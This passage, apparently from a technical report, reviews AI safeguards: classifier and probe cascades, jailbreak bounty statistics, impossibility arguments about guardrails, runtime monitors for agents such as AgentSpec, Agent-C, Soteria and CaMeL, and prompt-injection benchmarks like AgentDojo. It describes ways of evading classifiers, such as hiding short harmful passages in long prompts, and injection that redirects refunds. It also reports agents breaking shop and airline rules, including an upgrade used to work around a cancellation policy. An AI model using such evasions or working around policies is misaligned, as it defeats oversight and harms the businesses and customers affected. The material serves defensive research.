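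The final system uses the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges it combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

It uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. But a probe, like steering, needs access to the model's activations, so the shop could not add one to a rented model.

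Google also now runs probes on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that informed them, which focused on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and consults a language model only for scores in between. The combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

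Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long prompts. A probe that averages over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage in a long document. If 20 tokens score 5 and 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless document. Probes that use the highest score of any single token or short window worked better. Training on long prompts was another option, but it raised training costs more than tenfold. None of their methods significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

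### What the refusal rates show

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system usually scores live traffic without acting on the result. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the share of false refusals is at most 0.05%.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop. The two figures come from different constitutions and different traffic. For a closer comparison, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with the newer policy, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that figure the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the first cascade did:

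| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per thousand queries | Compute (older design = 100) | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
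| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last two systems are easy to confuse because the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses "production-grade" for a system with a 0.036% refusal rate, which is the first cascade's figure, while the full text uses it for the cascade with the probe. The large, well-supported improvement is the reduction in compute.

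### Counting vulnerabilities

To measure the robustness shown in the table, Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries testers had sent, rather than calculating an ASR. Anthropic had given the paid testers eight CBRN questions and asked for one strategy that would get answers to them all. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half of the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

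By this measure the exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, and the paper presents this as substantially greater robustness. But the rates rest on two events and 13 events. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a probability of *p* = 226/(226 + 695) = 0.245 of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. The expected number there would be 3.7, and the probability of two or fewer would be

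$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

So a split this favourable to the new system would arise about a quarter of the time even if it were no better. The same calculation gives 11% for the first cascade against the older design and 15% for the final system. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, the probability of eight or fewer would be between 4% and 5%. That is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but it does little to show which of them is best.

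Even these percentages depend on the assumption that vulnerabilities arise independently and at a steady rate per query. But testers use thousands of queries to refine one idea, and a talented person may find several attacks. For the later systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria, all of which could make vulnerabilities easier to find. But it also stopped counting queries against a limited credit, so testers may have sent more queries per discovery, which would lower the rate without any change in the classifier.

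The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected their first comparison much, because in the 2025 experiments the classifiers mattered far more than the model's own safety training. This is reasonable, but they did not test it by running both systems on the same model.

The time that attacks took is broadly consistent with these results. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same and took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no attack that got answers to all eight questions.

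The results depend heavily on who does the testing. The bounty programme found no attack that got the first cascade to answer all eight questions, but according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues give no result from such testers for the final system. "No universal jailbreak found" therefore means that a particular group found none in a limited time, and the history of the first cascade suggests that a stronger group could find one.

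### Whether any set of guardrails can be complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that some attack will always get through, whatever the defender does. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finitely described set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The paper appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and in June NIST announced it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

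Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". For large *n*, this is false for a prompt of a million zeros, since a short program can print them. But there are only finitely many programs of up to *n* bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. So the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

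Suppose a program searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program contains the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, and the rest has a fixed length, so for large *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits. If it output a prompt, it would be a short program for a prompt that is supposed to have none. The program therefore never stops, and the checker can never prove any of these true statements. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and extends the result to models with a finite limit on prompt length.

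The conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a guard classifier can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. The prompts in the proof also come from a set that Vassilev defines as those the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A classifier that blocked every message would satisfy the theorem's conditions and stop every attack, but it would also block every legitimate message.

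Vassilev also makes a less formal, more persuasive argument. Human language allows endless ways to express the same intent, many of them ambiguous, and a finite set of rules has to sort them all. A useful classifier must let through most harmless requests, including ones that closely resemble harmful requests. Some harmful requests will very plausibly get through with them, and experience with Constitutional Classifiers supports this. But this argument is empirical and covers only useful classifiers, so it doesn't prove that every possible classifier would let some harmful requests through.

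Other work proves limits on the safety rules themselves. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether a program may run. His example program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so nobody can currently certify it. He proves that no set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every safe program, although a gatekeeper that watches programs run can eventually catch every violation of a simple prohibition. He stresses that these worst-case results give no probability of harm, and in his simulations, randomly generated programs rarely caused the problem.

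*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no computationally efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Considering only efficient filters is closer to a defender's real situation, since a filter has to answer within a fraction of a second. The result shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't establish whether any deployed model is like them.

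The main reply to all arguments of this kind is that proving a successful prompt exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. Every combination lock can be opened by some combination, but a buyer still wants to know whether a thief would have to try a thousand or a trillion. Vassilev largely accepts this. He notes that his proof gives attackers no method, and he told NIST that the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

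That cost already varies greatly between models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they gave only lower bounds for those two. Overall, they estimated that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. If Vassilev is right, a successful prompt exists for all four models, so his argument can't be used to tell them apart.

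These costs apply to whole systems, including the models' own training, and to one search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a better attacker might spend less than their lower bounds. An attacker also has to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then share it. Vassilev warns that a weakness found in one company's system is soon exploited in others that share it. A high cost of discovery therefore protects a deployer only while the discovery stays private or until the deployer fixes the weakness. For this reason, he recommends that defenders have their own testers search constantly for weaknesses, update their systems frequently and plan how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

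## Policy checks on the actions of agents

A policy monitor can check the shop's refund rule exactly by searching the log for a successful identity check, whereas a guard classifier has to estimate harm from wording. But computer scientists showed long before language model agents existed that not every exact rule can be enforced.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has access only to the run so far. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Theorists call these policies safety properties and paraphrase them as "nothing bad happens". If *P* is the set of runs that a policy permits, *P* is a safety property when every forbidden run *σ* satisfies

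$$\exists\, i\;\; \forall \rho:\;\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\rho \notin P$$

where *σ* with the subscript ≤ *i* is the first *i* steps of the run and *ρ* is any continuation. In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that no continuation can rescue. The refund rule fits this definition, since an identity check after the refund comes too late.

Other policies, called liveness properties, require that something good eventually happens. Suppose the shop also promises a refund to everyone who returns a parcel. However long the agent delays, it could still issue the refund at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the agent would prevent it from ever issuing the refund.

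In later work on edit automata (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also hold back an action or insert one of their own. Such a monitor could delay the message "your return is complete" until the refund has gone through, or issue the refund itself. It can enforce some promises that a monitor limited to stopping the program can't. But someone has to specify which action to insert, and some actions can't be delayed.

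Because an agent's task normally ends, a monitor can treat finishing as an action and block it while a refund is outstanding. The monitor can enforce this rule because it is a safety property. But the monitor still can't make the agent issue the refund, and the agent may try other things until it runs out of steps.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforcement

Written in AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, the refund rule could look like this:

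```
rule @refund_needs_identity
trigger issue_refund
check   !identity_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition is an ordinary function that the shop has to write, in plain pseudocode:

```
identity_verified(log, refund):
    for each earlier call in log:
        if call is look_up_customer
           and call succeeded
           and the customer found owns refund.order:
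            return true
    return false
```

AgentSpec evaluates the condition before the refund call runs and stops the agent if the log has no matching lookup. A change in the agent's environment or the end of its task can also trigger a rule. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can require the user's confirmation, prompt the model to reconsider, or run a chosen action. If the shop's rule called the customer lookup instead of stopping the agent, its monitor would be a simple version of the monitors that insert actions.

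The rule is short because the function does the difficult checking. If the programmer forgot the line that checks who owns the order, a customer who had proved their own identity could get a refund for anyone's order, and the monitor would record no violation.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For the code agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper claims over 90%. The difference probably comes from two categories in which none of the agent's programs contained the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

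The household agent controlled a robot and was told to do dangerous things, such as pour water onto a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of these instructions without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. The driving agent obeyed traffic law in every run with the rules, but the test had only eight scenarios, all chosen because an agent without the rules had broken the law in them.

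Evaluating the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.1 for the household agent, compared with average running times of 25.4 and 9.8 seconds. These figures exclude the time it takes for a user to confirm an action or a model to reconsider it.

### Agent-C: rules about order

In AgentSpec, the shop has to write its own search through the log. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents a system called Agent-C whose rule language already contains terms such as "Before" and "After". Agent-C translates each rule into a logical formula. The refund rule becomes

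$$\forall t\,\big[\,a_t = \text{refund}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\; a_{t'} = \text{lookup} \,\wedge\, r_{t'} = \text{owner}(o)\,\big]$$

Here *a* is the call at a given time and *r* is its result. The formula allows the agent to refund an order *o* only if it has already looked up a customer and found the owner of *o*. Agent-C can get the owner's name from the shop's database through read-only functions that the tool developers supply.

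Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the log and uses a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas, to check whether the run could still comply. If the agent proposes a refund without an earlier lookup, the check fails, because any later lookup would come after the refund.

An "After" rule requires a later action, such as issuing a refund after accepting a returned parcel. The solver returns yes for as long as the run continues, since the refund could still come. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds a marker meaning that no more calls will follow. If the refund is still missing, the solver returns no and the run ends in an error state. The proof of compliance covers only runs that end without this error. As Schneider's result would suggest, Agent-C can detect a missing refund but can't guarantee that the agent issues it.

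Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating it. If it has access to the token probabilities, it lets the model write the function's name and arguments, then sends the complete call to the solver. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes it and samples again. This builds on constrained decoding, but the constraint depends on the agent's whole history. Without that access, as with a rented model, Agent-C has to send the entire prompt again after each failure. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model, deleting and resampling used 24% fewer input tokens than prompting again and completed 42% of tasks instead of 37%.

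The main test was τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second model plays the customer. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and a task counts as completed only if the agent also broke no rule:

| Model and domain | Conformance alone | With Agent-C | Completed alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
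| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The number of completed tasks rose slightly under enforcement, partly because of how completion was defined. A task that the agent finished by breaking a rule counted as a failure, so the agent gained a completed task whenever it found a permitted route after a block. The gains are still evidence that the agent often found such a route.

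The developers also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. In retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of the 17 and completed the harmful goal in five. For example, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, which its system prompt forbade. With Agent-C, it broke no rules in these tasks, though 17 tasks are too few to say much about rare failures.

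Agent-C also did better than AgentSpec in most of these tests. With Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and completed 37% of tasks, while Agent-C reached 100% and completed 53%. On airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more, 39% against 36%. Agent-C's developers translated the policies into AgentSpec's language. Since AgentSpec's conditions can be arbitrary code, some of its violations may be due to this translation rather than the language.

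The same comparison measures running time more realistically. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds on average without any guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's own checks take milliseconds, so most of its extra time probably comes from what the agent does after AgentSpec blocks an action.

### Soteria: a way forward after a block

An agent may give up when its call is blocked, or it may already have done something that leaves no permitted way to finish the task. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having the agent write a plan, which a program checks before the agent makes its first call.

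A language model first drafts formulas that formalise the policy, and people correct them. Each tool also gets a contract that specifies the conditions its inputs must meet and what its output guarantees. For each task, a planning model then writes a plan in a small programming language, as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. For example, a plan for cancelling a flight might have the agent cancel the reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuse.

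A program called a verifier then examines every path through the plan. It checks that each call meets its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck and that no path breaks a rule. If it finds an error, the planner gets a description of it and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. If no plan passes all the checks, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

Checking a plan partly avoids the limit on monitors, because the plan includes the steps the agent might take later. For example, one rule in the tests requires an agent that has written a file to read it back later. The verifier can reject a plan if any path omits this step, whereas a monitor can only detect the omission at the end. In Soteria's usual mode, however, the agent may depart from its plan, and the guarantee then no longer covers rules that require a later action. A stricter mode permits only the steps in the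 plan.

During the task, a monitor also checks every call against the formulas. He and colleagues illustrate this with an airline rule that the agent must confirm that a customer hasn't flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it:

| Proposed call | Log before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up reservation RES123 | Empty | Permit |
| Cancel RES123 | Lookup | Block, because the flight check is missing |
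| Check that no flight has been flown | Lookup | Permit; the result is "true" |
| Cancel RES123 | Lookup, then flight check with result "true" | Permit |

The monitor blocks the sequence "look up, cancel" and permits "look up, check, cancel". If the flight check had returned "false", the monitor would have blocked the second attempt to cancel as well. After a block, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of its plan.

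The evaluation used four models on 207 tasks. They came from the airline and retail parts of *τ²-Bench* and from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files, documents and terminals. Soteria had 100% conformance throughout, while no other method exceeded 93%. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| Test | Conformance alone | Completed alone, by any means | Completed alone, within the rules | Completed with Soteria |
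|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 82.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 87.7% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon, 43 tasks | 55.8% | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, the agent finished fewer tasks with Soteria than it had finished without it, by whatever means. On retail tasks, the large gain came mostly from getting the agent to act. With a plan, it made the required change in every task that needed one, but without a plan it did so in only 57% of them and handed 23 customers over to a human.

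The retail baseline may also be unusually low because He and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to low. In Agent-C's test, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of similar tasks without help, although that test used different simulated customers and a different version of the benchmark.

He and colleagues also tested Soteria on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, adding its parts one at a time. Verifying the plan raised the share of tasks completed within the rules only from 44% to 46%, and ready-made plans for common procedures raised it to 50%. Adding the monitor raised that share to 60% and conformance from 80% to 100%. This suggests that a verified plan helps mainly when combined with a monitor.

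For this model, it is also uncertain how much Soteria improves on AgentSpec, a simpler monitor. In a repeat with five runs and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks on average and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec's conformance was lower, at 91.2%. Planning also raised the cost of airline tasks, which with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without any guardrail. Soteria was cheaper on Toolathlon, where it needs only one plan per task.

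### CaMeL: where each value came from

A rule about the order of tool calls won't stop a note planted by an attacker from redirecting an honest customer's refund. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere that tries to prevent such attacks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a name or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls, so an instruction planted in the untrusted material can't add a step to the program.

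A planted instruction can still change a value. In one of the paper's examples, the program reads messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends a message to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel could supply a different address. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their records. Before each call, a policy function checks the records of the arguments. The shop's policy could reject a refund if the account number came from a parcel note, regardless of what the note said.

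*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits an agent to certain system functions. If a sandbox permits email, an attack can still send out secrets in an ordinary-looking message, whereas CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. The paper also warns that CaMeL's restricted Python retains features that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, such as error handling that changes the order of steps.

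CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it defends against prompt injections but not jailbreaks. This design treats a dishonest customer who asks for a refund without an identity check as trusted, so the shop would still need its refund rule. The separation also makes some honest requests awkward to handle. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, the planner has to choose the steps without reading the email.

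CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they don't naturally express duties for later. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. In their main example, an agent works for a security team, and every incident ticket it creates must eventually be resolved or passed on. They write this as

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{create} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\,(\text{resolve} \vee \text{escalate}))$$

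In the formulas that CaMeLoT checks, **AG** means "at every point on every path" and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and checks the formula on all paths. It was tested on seven unsafe plans, written by hand to break rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This illustrates the difference between the two systems but doesn't measure how common such failures are.

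Checks made before execution and checks made during the run complement each other. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies before execution, but others depended on facts that become known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT also treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

### AgentDojo and its three measures

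A test of defences against prompt injection has to record both what happens to the user's task and what the attacker achieves. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a widely used benchmark that does this in simulated banking, workspace, travel and Slack environments. It pairs each user task with attackers' goals, and for each pair it plants an attack in the material that the agent reads. It has three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
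|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | User tasks solved with no attack present | All user tasks |
| Utility under attack | Pairs in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects | All pairs |
| Targeted attack success rate | Pairs in which the attacker's goal is met | All pairs |

If a tester combines 20 user tasks with five attacker goals, there are 100 pairs. An agent that solves 16 of the 20 tasks without an attack has a benign utility of 80%. If it solves the user's task cleanly in 60 pairs and carries out the attacker's goal in 25, its utility under attack is 60% and its ASR is 25%. In the other 15 pairs, it does neither. Each pair counts as one base request in this ASR.

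The ASR can be misleading without the other two measures. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default prompt. But the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details, so some of its apparent resistance was inaction. The researchers changed the prompt to make the agent act without asking for clarification.

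*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by AutoDojo still succeeded against PIGuard in 8.2% of cases.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. In another 22, CaMeL permitted the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked another 17. These are false refusals because there was no attack, and a shop would find a rate of 18% hard to accept. The comparison didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks the model would have completed without CaMeL. It also doesn't include an attack success rate.

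### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C and Soteria both report 100% conformance. Soteria, at least, uses the same formulas to block calls and to define violations in the scoring, so 100% is the only possible result if the monitor works as designed. This is good evidence that the software applies the formulas correctly, but whether the agent follows the airline's policy also depends on how well the formulas express it.

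It is easy to make mistakes when translating a policy into a formula. The retail policy in Agent-C's test lets customers identify themselves by either email address or name and postcode, but the paper's example formula for it accepts only the email lookup. The formula is probably simplified for readers, but a shop that used it unchanged would refuse service to customers who identified themselves by name and postcode.

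He and colleagues took a few hours per domain to formalise the policies, which produced 24 formulas for the airline and 33 for the retailer. They report correcting some wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results, so their first careful review had missed errors. A shop that deployed the first version would have had 100% conformance to a set of formulas that contained those errors.

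Models also make such errors when they write the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and examples. For the household agent, 95.6% of the cases these rules stopped were dangerous (the precision), but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases (a recall of 71.0%). Elsewhere the paper gives 95.6% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which contradicts the recall. One rule banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant. For the driving agent, o1 applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

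Agent-C provides some more encouraging evidence. On the retail tasks, rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same conformance and task completion as the handwritten ones, but the test used only one small model as the agent and included no dishonest customers.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave less room for error by having the model choose from fixed templates, such as "*b* is allowed only after *a*", which ordinary code turns into formulas. The code rejects any template that names a nonexistent tool, but it can't detect when a valid template expresses the wrong rule.

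Correct formulas can still leave out part of a policy. In one of Soteria's airline tasks, an agent without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues regard this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their two formulas for cancellation require only that no flight has been flown and that the reservation meets at least one of four conditions, one of which is a business-class ticket. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again and checked the flights would satisfy both formulas. Preventing this would require another rule about the upgrade.

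Soteria's formulas also cover only rules that a program can check from the log of tool calls. An airline's rule against giving customers false information about their rights, for example, would need other enforcement, such as a guard classifier on the replies.

Finally, a monitor can make the wrong decision if the information it receives is wrong. Soteria's verification assumes that tools behave as their contracts state, and its monitor aborts the task if a result shows otherwise. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the shop's data between the check and the call. If two agents handled the same order at once, both could confirm that it had not been refunded and then issue the refund. Neither system can block a refund that bypasses the monitor, as Toyoda and colleagues' list of unmonitored paths implies.

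## Comparing a defended system with its baseline

Agent-C and Soteria ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor was the only planned difference, so it is the likely cause of the change in results. Other studies vary the attack on a fixed system or compare a model with its predecessor, so a difference between two rates reflects the change of attack or model instead.

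### Which baseline answers which question

Suppose the shop adds a guard classifier to its assistant, and attacks then succeed on 6% of base requests. The shop could compare this rate with at least three others:

| Baseline | What differs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked system without the defence | The defence | How many successful attacks does the defence prevent? |
| The base request without an attack | The attack | How much does the attack add to what the system does anyway? |
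| The previous model | Everything the developer changed | Is the new release harder to attack? |

Sharma and colleagues report that adding classifiers to a model under attack cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This drop measures what the classifiers contributed, but not how often the model would have answered the same questions without an attack.

To measure how often the base requests succeed without an attack, a tester sends them unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as a special case of an attack that leaves the text as it is. The result is therefore also an attack success rate, and the tester must measure it with the same judge and the same number of attempts. If the attack gets ten attempts and the plain request gets one, some of the difference between the two rates may come from the extra attempts.

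A comparison with the previous model is the hardest to interpret because a developer may change the training, the system prompt and the filters between releases. The older model may also have produced fewer harmful answers simply because it lacked the necessary information.

A tester who switches the attack and the defence on and off separately gets four rates. With invented figures for the shop:

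| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 5% |
| Attacked request | 45% | 6% |

The classifier cuts the violation rate under attack by 39 percentage points. But it stops only half of the violations that customers can get by asking plainly, and with the classifier in place, an attack raises the violation rate by just one point. If the shop had measured only the bottom row, it would probably spend the next month trying to stop attacks, although most of the remaining violations can be produced without one.

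### A paired test on 200 requests

The 45% and 6% are more informative if the tester runs the same 200 attacked requests against both versions of the system. Each request then has a pair of results:

| | Succeeds with the defence | Fails with the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the defence | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Fails without the defence | 2 | 108 | 110 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

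A fall in attack success rate from 45% to 6% is an absolute reduction of 39 percentage points and a relative reduction of 39/45, or about 87%. A fall from 0.45% to 0.06% is also a relative reduction of 87%, but it would prevent only about four successes per thousand attacked requests, so a report should give both rates as well as the relative reduction.

Another 200 requests of the same kind would give somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Taken separately, the intervals are about 38% to 52% for the undefended rate and 3.5% to 10% for the defended one. For the difference, let *b* = 80 be the requests that succeed only without the defence, *c* = 2 those that succeed only with it, and *n* = 200. The usual approximation is

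$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n} = 0.39 \pm 0.07$$

so the true reduction is probably between 32 and 46 points. For the relative reduction, the tester works with the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates, 12/90, whose standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{90 \times 12}} = \sqrt{\frac{82}{1080}} \approx 0.28$$

After conversion back to percentages, the interval for the relative reduction runs from 77% to 92%.

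McNemar's test asks whether chance alone could explain the difference. It ignores the 118 requests that had the same result both times and considers only the 82 that changed. If the defence had no effect, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 80 to 2 is

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 82 + 3321}{2^{82}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-21}$$

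Many statistics programs instead report (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), which is 74.2 here. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

A split of 80 to 2 is clearly lopsided without a test, but closer results are harder to judge. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of the 200 requests without a defence and on 12 with it. If the defence stopped nine attacks and one new attack succeeded, McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.02. If it stopped 14 and six new ones succeeded, the totals are the same but the probability is 0.12. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a tester publishes only the totals. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give 0.14 in either case.

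An attack that fails against the baseline can succeed against the defended system by chance, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random and a response can change even when nothing else does. Chance can also turn a success into a failure, and McNemar's test allows for changes in both directions.

The test assumes that the 200 requests are independent. If the tester made them by applying ten attacks to each of 20 base requests, results from the same base request would probably be correlated, and the intervals above would be too narrow. The tester should then compare results by base request, which is also the unit used to calculate the ASR.

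Confidence intervals and significance tests account only for chance. Chouldechova and colleagues set two further conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own probability. If the tester allowed one attempt with the defence and ten without it, the comparison would fail the first condition however small the p-value.

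### Zero successes in 100 trials

Testers often report that no attack succeeded. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 100 trials gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A defence that fails 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of blocking all 100 attacks in a test. An attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts against it could expect about 30 successes.

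If no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of independent trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the true success rate. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 such trials without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. A hundred rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials, because a classifier that catches one will probably catch most of the others.

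The same uncertainty affects rankings. A defence that lets through none of 100 attacks would rank above one that lets through three of a separate 100. But even if the two were equally good, all three successful attacks would be against the same defence about a quarter of the time.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, has tried to standardise the comparison between attacked and unattacked requests. In *AILuminate Security* (2025), Goel, Parrish and colleagues define the Resilience Gap as

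$$\text{Resilience Gap} = S_{\text{plain}} - S_{\text{attacked}}$$

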